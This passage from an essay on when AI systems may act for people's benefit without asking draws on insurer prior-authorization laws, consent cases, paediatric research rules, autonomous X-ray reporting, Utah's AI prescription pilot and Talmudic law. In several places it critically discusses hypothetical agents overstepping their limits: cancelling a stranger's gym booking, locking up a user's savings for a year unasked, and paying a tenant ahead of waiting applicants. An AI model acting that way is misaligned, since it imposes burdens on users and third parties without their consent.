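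States may not need to require insurers to check their AI's approvals, because an ordinary insurer pays for wrong ones and so already has a reason to look for them. A wrong refusal saves the insurer money and harms the patient, so the law has to guard against it. In traditional Medicare, by contrast, the doctor earns money from the treatment and taxpayers pay for it, and before WISeR nobody in between had much reason to object. The benefit-burden rule therefore seems safer where whoever runs the AI also pays for its wrong approvals.

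Even for insurers, financial interest is not a safeguard against cheap treatments that harm people, such as a needless course of strong painkillers. The treating doctor has usually judged the treatment suitable, but that check is not independent when the doctor is paid for each procedure. CMS may eventually exempt doctors with a good record from full review, which would at least focus the checks on the approvals most likely to be wrong.

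### A hundred hours for 300,000 refusals

A clinician's signature on a refusal protects patients only if the clinician has considered the case. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, a large insurer, used software to compare each claim with a list of tests and treatments it accepted for a given diagnosis. The company's doctors then signed refusals in batches for the claims that didn't match, without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

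At that speed, 300,000 refusals take about 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one doctor. Real review therefore costs insurers a lot of money, and a legislature that wants it should expect them to look for ways to avoid the expense.

The case doesn't fit the new laws exactly. Cigna replied that the software was a simple matching tool that sped up payment, and that the reviews happened after treatment, so nobody went without care. Patients could still be left with the bill. KFF Health News reports that Cigna's chief executive has since told Congress the company never uses AI for a denial. But the investigation shows how a company can keep a physician in the process while the software effectively decides.

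Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state laws he had seen require a person to sign off on the AI's decision but don't specify what that means or how much review is enough. He expects people to grow a little lazy over time and approve whatever the computer suggests.

Some states have tried to be more specific. In Washington, the reviewing clinician must consider the doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Iowa requires a signed statement of the specific reasons for a refusal, and the doctor who requested the care can ask for a conversation with a qualified reviewer within seven business days. A physician who may have to defend a decision to a colleague has a reason to read the file. However, AI can now draft a convincing list of specific reasons in seconds, so a detailed statement is weaker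 evidence of careful review than it used to be.

The same problem occurs in hiring. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, looked at employers that used software to score job applicants. Most believed that their managers made the decisions, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that the software often did. In one case study, managers read the applications that the software had marked green, and barely glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. They gave more attention to the favourable decisions, as one would expect of busy people with jobs to fill, but the benefit-burden rule requires the reverse.

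The regulator makes employers choose between having someone give each candidate real consideration and admitting that the decision is automated, which requires them to offer legal safeguards, including a right to human intervention. An insurer covered by California's law does not have the second option, because it may not automate refusals, so it has a stronger reason than an employer does to claim that a quick glance was a review.

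### What appeals can and cannot reveal

In 2023 Medicare Advantage insurers wholly or partly refused about 3.2 million requests for prior authorization, according to KFF. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of these refusals, and the insurers reversed 81.7 per cent of the ones appealed. This doesn't show that four in five of all refusals were wrong, because people who appeal probably have better cases than people who don't.

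Reversals amount to just under 10 per cent of all refusals. The error rate could be that low if every refusal that nobody appealed was correct, or as high as 82 per cent if those refusals were wrong as often as the appealed ones. Even a reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was careless, since the doctor may have sent better records the second time.

A random sample avoids the bias of counting only the refusals that people appeal. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported on 250 refusals of prior authorization that large Medicare Advantage companies had issued during one week in June 2019. Clinicians and coverage experts reviewed the files and found that 13 per cent of the requests met Medicare's rules. The sample is small and predates the current generation of AI, but it suggests an error rate much nearer the bottom of the range. With a few million refusals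 a year, that rate would still mean several hundred thousand wrong refusals.

The same caution applies to the 90 per cent error rate often cited in arguments about AI. A lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealthcare used a model with that error rate to cut short elderly patients' care. Monahan describes such figures as the share of refusals that court filings allege were overturned on appeal, which is different from how often the software is wrong.

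In other kinds of insurance, appeals are rarer still. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025) reports that Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote the law, pointed out that insurers refused more than 49 million claims in 2021 and customers appealed fewer than 0.2 per cent of them. Many of the refused claims were probably small or plainly outside the plan. But with so few appeals, a right to later review can't correct many wrong refusals, so patients depend on what happens before the insurer refuses a claim.

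### How well do people check a machine's advice?

Ben Green's 2022 review of human oversight policies concluded that people mostly couldn't do the checking that governments expected of them. Green warned that such policies create "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026). His evidence came from older and simpler systems than today's, so it can't establish how well reviewers will check an AI that writes fluent reasons.

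A broader 2024 analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did slightly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in decision tasks. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. A physician's review should therefore help most where the insurer's software is poor, and may make decisions less accurate as the software improves.

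But the share of wrong refusals that the reviewer catches, *r* in the earlier cost model, matters most to patients, and general accuracy doesn't measure it.

Experiments from 2025 suggest that *r* can be low even when reviewers are well trained. Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. All of them had taken a course on using AI. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group averaged 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the others. So the training didn't stop bad advice from lowering scores, although many of the physicians evidently resisted some of it.

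Researchers at the University of Washington found a stronger effect among people without such training. They asked 528 participants to choose job candidates with the help of a simulated AI. When the AI showed no racial preference, or there was no AI, participants chose candidates of different races at about the same rate. When it strongly favoured one race, they followed its preference up to 90 per cent of the time, so their review was a weak safeguard against its bias.

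In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in an image-labelling task. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they found than when they only had to point them out. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who viewed it favourably. An insurer could easily create the same difficulty by letting a physician confirm a refusal with one click but requiring a written justification to overturn it.

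None of these experiments tested insurers' physicians, who know more about medicine than the average participant but also handle more cases and work for a company that saves money when they agree with a refusal. An insurer could test them by slipping refusals it knows are wrong into their work and counting how many they catch. It could also have physicians decide some cases before they see the software's recommendation.

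Texas's ban on automated recommendations to refuse care should, in principle, produce that kind of independence everywhere, but the independence would still be incomplete. If software approves all the easy requests, physicians know that it did not approve the ones that reach them, and they may treat that as a recommendation to refuse.

### Faster approvals and missing measurements

Insurers present AI mainly as a way to approve care faster. In February 2026 Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, announced a new system that it said would speed up approvals. In June 2025 dozens of insurers had promised, through their trade group AHIP, to issue at least 80 per cent of electronic approvals in real time by 2027, provided the doctor sends all the records. They also promised that clinicians would continue to review requests that, for clinical reasons, the insurers don't approve. The word "continue"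 suggests that this promise changed little, but it may help people in the self-insured plans that state laws can't reach.

The speed matters because the stroke patient can't begin rehabilitation until the insurer answers. Some insurers have willingly accepted the clinician requirement. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Nebraska, for example, welcomed its state's act in *Ensuring Transparency in Prior Authorization Act signed into law*. Others object mainly to having many different laws. Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans, a trade group for nonprofit insurers, told KFF Health News that dealing with a patchwork of rules takes time away from getting patients the right care.

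States have begun to collect figures that might show whether the laws work. Washington requires insurers to report the percentage of their refusals that AI aided (National Law Review, *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws*, 2026). Maryland requires quarterly reports on refusals, including whether software played a part, and its insurance commissioner can investigate a sharp rise (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, 2026). A more useful figure would be how often clinicians disagreed with the software. If they almost never did, either the software would be nearly perfect or the clinicians would not be checking it, and reviewers could check a sample of files to find out which.

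It is too early to know what most of these laws have changed. Georgia's law and Iowa's clinician requirement don't apply until January 2027, and Washington's law took effect only in June 2026. Schwarcz called the likely effect of the state laws unclear. California offers the best chance of an early answer, because its law has applied since January 2025 and researchers can compare the plans it covers with self-insured plans, which it can't regulate. If the law protects patients, wrong refusals should have fallen further in the covered plans than in self-insured plans run by the same companies. Researchers would have to re-examine a random sample of approvals as well as refusals, since an insurer could reduce its wrong refusals by approving more unnecessary treatment.

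## What does medicine allow to be done for a patient's benefit without asking?

A surgeon can't operate until the patient agrees, even if an insurer has agreed to pay and the operation would certainly help, so consent law doesn't follow the benefit-burden rule. But an expected benefit does give more freedom to doctors when a patient can't decide, and to researchers under US rules on studies with children. Some newer medical software also acts alone, or nearly alone, when it finds nothing wrong.

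### An operation on the other ear

Anna Mohr consulted Cornelius Williams, an ear specialist in St Paul, Minnesota, about her right ear and agreed to an operation on it. Once she was unconscious, Williams examined her left ear, which he hadn't been able to see properly before, and found it in worse condition than the right. He left the bones of the right ear alone and operated on the left. Another doctor, who was there at Mohr's request, felt the diseased bone with a probe and raised no objection.

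Mohr sued, claiming that the operation had damaged her hearing. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), Minnesota's supreme court accepted that Williams had operated skilfully and that the operation was "of a generally beneficial nature". But it held that operating without her consent would still be an assault and battery, unless there was an emergency. The benefit and the surgeon's good faith would affect only how much he owed her. One jury had already awarded $14,322.50, which the trial judge thought excessive, and a second jury later awarded $3,500.

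An AI following the forecast version of the benefit-burden rule could have done what Williams did, since it would have expected the patient to gain. Sending the decision to a human reviewer would not have supplied Mohr's consent. Williams had a second opinion, but in its second *Mohr v. Williams* judgment (1906), the Minnesota Supreme Court found no evidence that the other doctor had authority to speak for Mohr. A check by any human with power over the decision can satisfy the benefit-burden rule, but consent law requires the patient's agreement.

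The best-known statement of the reason comes from *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital*, a 1914 decision of the New York Court of Appeals. Mary Schloendorff had agreed to an examination under ether but testified that she had told her doctor there must be no operation. A surgeon removed a tumour while she was unconscious. She later developed gangrene and lost some of her fingers. The doctors disputed her account, but the court assumed for the appeal that it was true. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that any mentally competent adult has a right to decide "what shall be done with his own body". The right doesn't depend on whether the surgeon judges the benefit correctly, so more accurate predictions wouldn't remove the need to ask.

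Schloendorff lost her case because she had sued the hospital, and the court held only the surgeons responsible. She had told a night nurse and the doctor who gave her the ether that she didn't want an operation, but neither took part in it. A similar failure could occur when several AI agents share a task, because a user who tells one agent not to spend money will expect the others to know.

### The risk a doctor didn't mention

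Patients can agree to treatment without knowing enough to make a real choice. *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a UK Supreme Court case, concerned a pregnant woman with diabetes. Diabetic women tend to have larger babies, so she had a 9 to 10 per cent risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her, believing that most diabetic women would ask for a caesarean if they knew and that this would be against their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and lack of oxygen severely injured him.

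The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this patient would. Whether a risk is material therefore doesn't depend on its probability alone. The judges discussed an Australian case, *Rogers v Whitaker*, in which an operation carried a risk of blindness in one eye. The patient was already blind in the other, so even a tiny risk mattered a great deal to her.

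Montgomery's doctor made much the same mistake as the imaginary agent that locked up its user's savings for a year without asking. Both may be right about what is best for most people, but the user knows about the deposit due in March, and a patient knows how much she fears a particular injury. Lady Hale added that a patient may weigh her own values alongside the medical risks, whatever doctors think of her decision.

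The judgment also bears on how an agent should ask. Doctors don't fulfil their duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by routinely collecting signatures. They also can't wait for questions, because patients who know least about a risk are least able to ask about it. An agent that put an approval button under three screens of terms would fail this standard, but one that told the user in a single sentence that they can't withdraw the money until next year might meet it.

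The court considered several arguments against such a duty. Some patients would rather trust their doctor, consultations are short, and fear of lawsuits may make doctors defensive. The judges replied that patients can decline to hear about risks, and that respect for their dignity justifies the extra trouble. An agent's user could similarly decide in advance not to hear about small purchases, which would be essential if the agent handled dozens of errands a day.

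Consent law also differs from the benefit-burden rule in that a doctor needs a patient's permission to give a helpful treatment, but not to withhold one the doctor considers futile or inappropriate. California's law sets nearly the opposite rule for an insurer's AI, which may approve care but may not refuse it on medical grounds. The two rules can coexist because they control different steps. A patient can still decline a treatment after an insurer approves it, but can't decline an operation that has already been done.

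### When a patient can't decide

Doctors may treat an unconscious person in an emergency without consent. The court in *Mohr* gave two examples: a badly injured patient who needs prompt treatment to save life or limb, and a patient whose surgeon discovers an unexpected danger during an agreed operation. This fits Shiffrin's view that preventing a worse harm can justify imposing a lesser one without consent, while providing a pure benefit cannot.

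But neither danger nor unconsciousness is enough alone, because the exception covers only decisions that can't wait until the patient is able to make them. Mohr was unconscious when Williams found the disease in her left ear, and treating it may well have been good for her, but he could have let her wake up and asked. The Minnesota Supreme Court noted in 1906 that he had known of an obstruction in that ear for nearly three weeks without investigating it, which made it harder to believe there was an emergency.

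A personal agent could follow a similar rule when its user is asleep or on a flight. If someone is emptying the user's bank account, the agent could freeze the card at once, but switching to a better savings rate can usually wait until the user is available. This reverses the benefit-burden rule, but only while the user can't respond.

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* covers people who can't make a decision because of an impairment of the mind or brain. A care worker who helps a man with advanced dementia to wash doesn't need a court's approval. Under section 5, the worker must take reasonable steps to establish whether he can decide about washing for himself, and must reasonably believe both that he can't and that the help is in his best interests. The worker then has the same legal protection as if the man had been able to consent and had consented, but can still be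 liable for negligence.

The Act makes the first condition hard to meet. It presumes that people have capacity, requires practical help with the decision before anyone concludes that they lack it, and forbids treating them as incapable merely because they choose unwisely. Capacity also depends on the decision, so someone who can't manage an investment may still be able to choose lunch. In the housing example, an AI's prediction that a tenant will fall behind on the rent is a reason to doubt her choice, but it doesn't show that she is unable to choose. This law would therefore give the AI no basis for overriding her.

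"Best interests" means more than the outcome a doctor would prefer. The decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes, beliefs and values, and whether and when the person is likely to regain capacity. They must also encourage the person to take part and, where practicable, consult carers and others with an interest in the person's welfare. An AI with access to years of someone's messages might be unusually good at collecting evidence of their wishes. But a valid advance refusal can prevent treatment even if everyone else thinks it would help.

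Once someone lacks capacity, the Act applies stricter conditions to greater burdens. Anyone who restrains the person must reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to that person, and the restraint must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of the harm. Depriving someone of liberty requires a court order or formal authorisation, unless it is needed to give life-sustaining treatment or take another vital step while a court is deciding. These conditions resemble the benefit-burden rule, but they apply only to people who are unable to make the decision themselves, so the usual reason to ask is already gone.

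### Research that might help a child

US rules on research with children come closer to the benefit-burden rule. Children can't legally consent, so their parents give permission. If the children are old enough, researchers also seek their agreement, called assent. For studies that HHS, the US health department, conducts or funds, the conditions depend partly on whether the study might benefit the children in it. An institutional review board, a committee that checks research before it starts, decides which conditions apply.

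| Section of the rules | Kind of study | Main conditions | Parents' permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.404 | No more than minimal risk | Provision for permission and assent | One parent can be enough |
| 46.405 | More than minimal risk, with a prospect of direct benefit to the child | The benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as with the available alternatives | One parent can be enough |
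| 46.406 | More than minimal risk and no direct benefit, but likely to yield knowledge about the child's condition | Only a minor increase over minimal risk, experiences similar to those the child would expect anyway, and knowledge of vital importance | Normally both parents |
| 46.407 | Other research on a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare | Approval by the health secretary after expert advice and public comment | Normally both parents |

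A prospect of direct benefit therefore removes the cap on risk in 46.406, though the benefit must still justify the risk. It can also reduce the number of parents who must agree. If the benefit is important to the child's health and available only through the research, the board may let the study proceed without the child's assent.

However, the prospect of benefit doesn't exempt these studies from prior review, because the board has to examine them to decide whether the benefit is real. This is a precedent for adjusting the conditions an action must meet, but it only weakly supports letting an AI skip review by classifying its own action as a benefit.

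The rules also set a baseline for judging benefit. Under 46.405, a study's balance of benefit and risk must at least match that of the available alternatives, so it isn't enough to leave a child better off than no treatment would. *Does benefit justify research with children?* gives the example of a trial that would unfairly deprive children of competent treatment because it offers some medical benefit but much less than standard care. A housing office that used this baseline couldn't call €4,000 a benefit if it could just as well have paid €6,000.

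Much depends on whether a trial is said to offer a "direct benefit", so researchers have an incentive to stretch the term. The FDA's *Ethical Considerations for Clinical Investigations of Medical Products Involving Children* (2022), draft guidance on the US drug regulator's own parallel rules, requires less evidence for a prospect of benefit than for proof that a treatment works. This lower standard is hard to avoid, since a trial would be unnecessary if its drug had already proved effective in children, but it leaves room for optimistic claims of benefit. *More than one and less than many*, a review of the ethics of early gene and cell therapy trials in children, describes a dispute over whether the earliest trials can ever offer a direct benefit.

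The bioethicist Nancy King separates direct benefit, which comes from the treatment under study, from collateral benefit, which comes from being in a study at all. Children in a trial may see doctors more often and be monitored more closely. SACHRP, a committee that advises the health secretary on research, recommended in 2023 that the draft guidance make clear that such "inclusion benefits" cannot justify the risks of a study's treatment. Without that limit, a company could add free check-ups to a risky study and claim a direct benefit to the children.

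### Judging each procedure separately

A study that benefits children usually also includes procedures that don't benefit them. Suppose a trial gives children a promising cancer drug and also takes an extra bone marrow sample solely for research. If the board labels the whole study beneficial, it could use the drug's expected benefit to justify the risk of the extra sample. But the children could get the drug without the sample, so the drug's benefit is a poor reason to take the sample.

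*The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* (Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues, 2012) describes component analysis, a solution by Charles Weijer and Paul Miller. The board examines each procedure separately, and the benefit of one can't justify the risk of another. In the cancer trial, the drug would have to satisfy the conditions for treatments that may help. The extra sample would have to pose no more than a minor increase over minimal risk, and the FDA thinks a marrow sample taken with topical pain relief might meet that limit.

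Whether a research procedure is acceptable also depends on the child's situation. SACHRP notes that a muscle biopsy done only for research may be acceptable for children with a muscle disease, who can expect such procedures anyway, but not for children with asthma.

Component analysis would reveal several of the hidden burdens an AI might create. The agent that moved Andrew up a gym waitlist did so by cancelling a stranger's booking. Its action as a whole helped the user, but the cancellation, judged as a separate step, plainly burdened someone else. An agent might also save its user €200 a year by switching electricity contracts, and send a broker the household's detailed meter readings in the process. If the user can get the cheaper contract without sharing the readings, the saving doesn't justify the disclosure.

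David Wendler and Franklin Miller proposed a rival method, the net risk test. The board also starts with each procedure, checking whether its own clinical benefit compensates the participant for its risks. If not, the remaining "net risk" must be low and justified by the study's social value. The board then adds up the net risks of all the procedures, because one extra blood test is trivial but thirty may not be. An AI that checked each step separately could similarly approve a long series of small burdens, so it would also need to keep a running total.

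A later version of the test, by Annette Rid and Wendler, also requires judging whether the benefits of other procedures justify a net risk. That brings back some of the offsetting that Weijer and Miller wanted to prevent. Bernabe and colleagues object to both methods because they think the methods confuse gathering facts about risks with deciding how much those risks matter. They would leave most of the first task to the people running the study and give the second to the committee. An AI could similarly list the steps of its plan and their likely effects, and leave someone else to decide how much those effects matter.

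### X-rays with nothing to report

ChestLink, software that became legal to sell in Europe in March 2022, has a narrower task. It looks for chest X-rays that probably show no abnormality and writes the reports without a radiologist, leaving all other scans to people, according to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*.

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, a 2023 study led by Louis Lind Plesner of a Copenhagen hospital, tested the software on scans from 1,529 patients. The software correctly cleared 120 of the 429 normal scans. Those 120 scans were 7.8 per cent of all the scans in the study. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* reports that the figure was 11.6 per cent among outpatients, who are more often healthy.

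The software missed far fewer abnormalities than the radiologists' original reports did.

| | Software missed | Radiologists' reports missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality | 10 of 1,100 patients (0.9%) | 299 of 1,078 patients (27.7%) |
| Critical abnormality | 1 of 617 patients (0.2%) | 39 of 597 patients (6.5%) |

The comparison somewhat favors the software because radiologists have to decide about every scan, while ChestLink could decline to decide on any that looked doubtful, including most of the normal ones. Some radiologists may also have left out minor findings that the patient's doctor already knew about.

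A patient who receives a normal report also needs to know how often such reports are wrong. The software cleared 130 scans, 120 normal and 10 abnormal, so about one in 13 of its normal reports was wrong. The share was this high because more than 70 per cent of the patients in the study had abnormal scans. It should be much lower in a clinic where most people are healthy.

When this kind of automation wrongly reports a scan as normal, the harm is hidden. The patient has no reason to question good news, and a tumour may grow for months before symptoms appear. A radiologist looks at the scans the software flags as suspicious and can correct a false alarm, but nobody looks at the ones it reports as normal. The benefit-burden rule is therefore misleading about where the danger lies in diagnosis. Patients want an accurate answer from a scan, and a normal result benefits them only if it is true.

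A radiologist who checked the cleared scans in the Danish sample, and caught abnormalities at the same rate as the original reports, would find about 7 of the 10 misses in 130 readings. If each reading cost €15, an invented figure, the check would pay for itself when a missed abnormality cost more than about €270 on average. That threshold is low, given that some misses are cancers. But scans the software misreads may be difficult for people too, and healthier patients would have fewer abnormalities to find.

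The alternative is to make the software stricter, so that it clears fewer scans. In 2024, Plesner's team tested a commercial tool on scans from 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals, as RSNA describes. Depending on the setting, the tool could clear between 24.5 and 52.7 per cent of the scans that had no significant findings, according to HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray*. At these strict settings, it made no more critical misses than radiologists' reports. When the researchers loosened the setting until the tool missed as many abnormal scans as the reports did, about twice as many of its misses were critical, a difference that a hospital would overlook if it compared only the number of mistakes.

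Both studies could count the scans that the software wrongly called normal because experts had examined the scans again. A hospital that relies on the software won't have that check unless it pays for one. Plesner's team suggested a larger trial in which radiologists would still review the automatic reports. After such a trial, a hospital could have radiologists read a random sample of cleared scans and look back at the earlier X-rays of patients who are later diagnosed with lung cancer.

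### Mammograms and the cancers found later

Breast screening seems well suited to automatic clearance, since the great majority of women screened don't have cancer. In 2020, Dembrower and colleagues used past mammograms from 7,364 Swedish women to simulate software clearing the mammograms with the lowest risk scores without a radiologist looking at them. Clearing the lowest 60 per cent would have missed none of the cancers that screening had originally found, and clearing the lowest 80 per cent would have missed 2.6 per cent.

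MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, tested a more cautious approach. Sweden normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, one radiologist read the lower-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, which cut the number of readings by 44 per cent. The trial therefore tested reducing human review of lower-risk scans, but it didn't test removing review entirely.

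Screening programmes have an unusually good way to look for false normals because they can count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. In results from early 2026, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in MASAI's AI group and 1.76 in the standard-reading group, so the reduced review did no worse. Not all interval cancers are mistakes, since some are too small to see at screening or grow afterwards. The count also takes about two years, during which a faulty program could wrongly clear many more women. A hospital would still need a faster check, such as regularly giving the software mammograms with known cancers.

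### Renewing a prescription in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced a partnership with the company Doctronic, describing it as the first state-approved US programme in which an AI can legally take part in decisions to renew prescriptions (Utah Department of Commerce launch announcement, 2026). The programme covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). A clinician must already have prescribed the drug, and each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days (TechTarget, *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). Like an insurer's approval software, the system is meant to approve clear cases and leave possible refusals to a person, so it passes doubtful cases to doctors.

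In May, while doctors were still reviewing the AI's work, the state published results for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. So for every 100 requests, the AI recommended six or seven renewals that a doctor did not support.

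A disagreement needn't mean that the AI was wrong or that the renewal would have hurt anyone. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, who might be inclined to agree with their company's product. Utah has since begun an independent review. The results can show how good the AI's recommendations are, but they can't show how safe the programme is without doctors until they include renewals that no doctor checked beforehand.

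A mistaken renewal is like a test result wrongly reported as normal, because either can lead the patient to think that nothing needs to change. Suppose a man takes a blood pressure drug that has begun to damage his kidneys. He feels well, answers the AI's questions honestly and receives another 90 days' supply. A doctor who read only his answers would probably renew the drug too, so a blood test, or a record of one, would be more useful than having a doctor review the same answers.

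In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), Utah's AI office considered whether the programme should require access to patients' existing health records. It weighed the advantages against the information that US clinicians usually have when they renew prescriptions. This comparison is fair if the aim is to match current practice, but a clinician's hurried renewal is a low standard for a system that could repeat the same omission across thousands of patients.

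As a planned safeguard, doctors will review the AI's output for the first 250 patients. If a dangerous mistake occurs once in 500 renewals, and each of those patients has one renewal, the doctors have about a 61 per cent chance of never seeing it. The review can reveal common errors, but finding rare ones requires continued checks after the AI starts to act alone.

State and federal law ordinarily doesn't allow an AI to handle prescriptions. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Utah waived those requirements for its AI prescription pilot, and that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Utah's medical board wants the pilot stopped (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*), and the state's licensing officials felt blindsided by it (Medical Economics, 2026, *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?*).

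Stopping the programme could also do harm. Patients who can't find or afford an appointment may run out of medicine, and going without a blood pressure drug can be more dangerous than taking it for another month without a check-up. To learn which risk is greater, Utah could compare patients who renew through the AI with similar patients who renew through a clinic, recording missed doses, overdue blood tests and hospital admissions over the following year.

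## What does the law ask of those who act for another's good?

A surgeon needs consent because the body belongs to the patient. Personal agents mostly handle money, bookings and contracts, where the law has long allowed some unrequested favours. Jewish law lets one person acquire a gift for another who knows nothing about it. German law lets a child accept a gift without asking a parent, and several European countries protect a neighbour who deals with a burst pipe while the owner is away. But if a trustee profits from helping, English law takes the profit away, even when the people he helped are better off.

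### Freedom for a slave, divorce for a wife

Under the Talmudic principle *zakhin le-adam she-lo be-fanav*, one person may acquire a benefit for another in that person's absence, but may impose a burden only in their presence. Stein Hain (2024) collects the main texts in *Acting in Someone Else's Interest without their Knowledge*. The oldest legal text of these comes from the Mishnah, a law code from around 200 CE. In it, a man gives a messenger two documents, one divorcing his wife and the other freeing his slave, then changes his mind before the messenger delivers either.

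Most of the rabbis held that a man who gave a messenger a document divorcing his wife or freeing his slave could still take back the divorce before it was delivered, but not the slave's freedom. Because freedom is a benefit, the messenger acquired it for the slave on receiving the document. Divorce is a burden because the wife loses her husband's support, so it has no effect until the document reaches her.

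Rabbi Meir thought the man could take back both. He pointed out that a priest's slave may eat *terumah*, produce reserved for priests, but not once he is freed. The majority replied that the slave had eaten it only as the priest's property and had no right to food from his master. They therefore took as their baseline what the slave could legally claim rather than what he happened to receive.

In a later passage, Kiddushin 42a, the rabbis look for a biblical source for the principle. In the Book of Numbers, one leader from each tribe is chosen to divide up the land of Israel, and the leaders seem to have acquired plots for people who never appointed them, including children. But a plot may be unwelcome, since some people prefer hills and others prefer valleys. Similarly, a cheap train ticket may be unwelcome if the train leaves at five in the morning.

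The rabbis then draw a different rule from the verse. When orphans divide their father's estate, a court appoints a guardian, who may act to their disadvantage if they will eventually benefit. *Zakhin*, a lesson from the Israeli Talmudic academy Yeshivat Har Etzion, explains that a guardian, for instance, sets aside part of the orphans' produce as *terumah* because they may not eat the rest until he does.

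So a volunteer may only confer benefits, while someone who trades a present burden for a later gain needs a court appointment. The forecast version of the benefit-burden rule does not make this distinction. An AI agent that locks up its user's savings to earn a higher rate is making the kind of decision a guardian makes, without having been given a guardian's powers.

### Whose idea of a benefit counts?

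Scholars of Jewish law disagree about why the principle works. Rashi, the best-known medieval commentator, and several others held that we can assume the absent person would have appointed the volunteer as an agent. The *Ketzot ha-Choshen*, an eighteenth-century commentary, argues instead that the law makes the appointment. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Zachin Le-Adam Shelo Be-Fanav as a Derivative of Shelichut* explains that the person's own tastes should decide what counts as a benefit if the principle rests on what they would have wanted, but a general standard of what is good for people seems to fit better if the law makes the appointment.

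Medieval authorities disagreed about whether a person's later reaction affects the validity of what a volunteer did for him. Marriage normally counts as a burden on a man because it obliges him to make payments to his wife, so a volunteer can't marry him to someone in his absence. But Nahmanides quotes a minority view that the marriage was valid from the start if the man is pleased when he hears of it. Solomon ibn Adret held that a slave freed through a volunteer stays free even if he objects.

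For a personal agent, the user's tastes seem the better standard, since the agent serves one person and can learn what that person likes. But relying on approval after the event leaves people uncertain in the meantime. Until the man hears the news, neither he nor the woman can know whether they are married. If an agent made bookings on the same basis, hotels and airlines wouldn't know whether they had a customer.

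The law usually protects absent recipients by giving them a right to refuse. Maimonides writes in his twelfth-century code that once a third party has taken possession of a gift, the giver can't withdraw it but the recipient may still turn it down. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Culmination of Shaliach* contrasts this with ordinary agency, where the result binds people as soon as the agent they appointed completes the task.

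A right to refuse works well for a field or a free album. It helps someone much less if they can't return to their earlier position, like the user whose savings are locked up for a year, and it doesn't help someone who never finds out what the agent did.

### One creditor among many

The principle also fails when a favour to one person harms others. Suppose Levi owes money to several people and can't repay them all. A volunteer takes some of Levi's property on behalf of Reuven, one of the creditors. According to Bava Metzia 10a, Reuven acquires nothing, because the other creditors would have less to collect.

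Rashi thought the seizure would succeed if Reuven had appointed the person who made it. On his view, creditors may compete through agents, but an outsider may not help one creditor against the others unasked. Other commentators applied the limit to appointed agents too. The *Ketzot* explains Rashi's distinction by arguing that something gained by burdening other people doesn't legally count as a benefit, so a volunteer can't be treated as having been appointed to provide it.

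A related discussion in Gittin 11b returns to the case of the slave, whose owner loses him when he is freed. According to the Talmud, an owner who tells a messenger to give the slave the document has in effect told the messenger to acquire it on the slave's behalf, and so has agreed to the loss.

There is an exception if the volunteer could have taken the property for himself. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Migu De-Zakhi Le-Nafshei* explains that if Levi owes money to both Reuven and Shimon, Shimon may collect for Reuven. One theory is that Shimon first collects his own debt and then passes the property on, which leaves the other creditors no worse off than if he had kept it. On this theory, Shimon couldn't collect $200 for Reuven if Levi owed Shimon only $100. Joseph Karo, who wrote the standard code of Jewish law in the sixteenth century, allowed this anyway, to the surprise of most later authorities.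 Medieval commentators used the same exception to explain why someone who finds lost property can pick it up for a friend.

Booking an open place in a gym class is like picking up lost property, since any member could take the place. But no member may cancel a stranger's booking, so the exception wouldn't cover what Andrew's agent did.

A housing grant from a fixed budget is more like the creditors' case. Suppose an office's AI notices that a tenant qualifies for help and pays her without being asked, ahead of people who have already applied. The looser definition of benefit considered earlier would allow this, because the other applicants don't yet have the money. The Talmudic limit is stricter because it also protects people still waiting for what they are owed.

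### What a German child may accept

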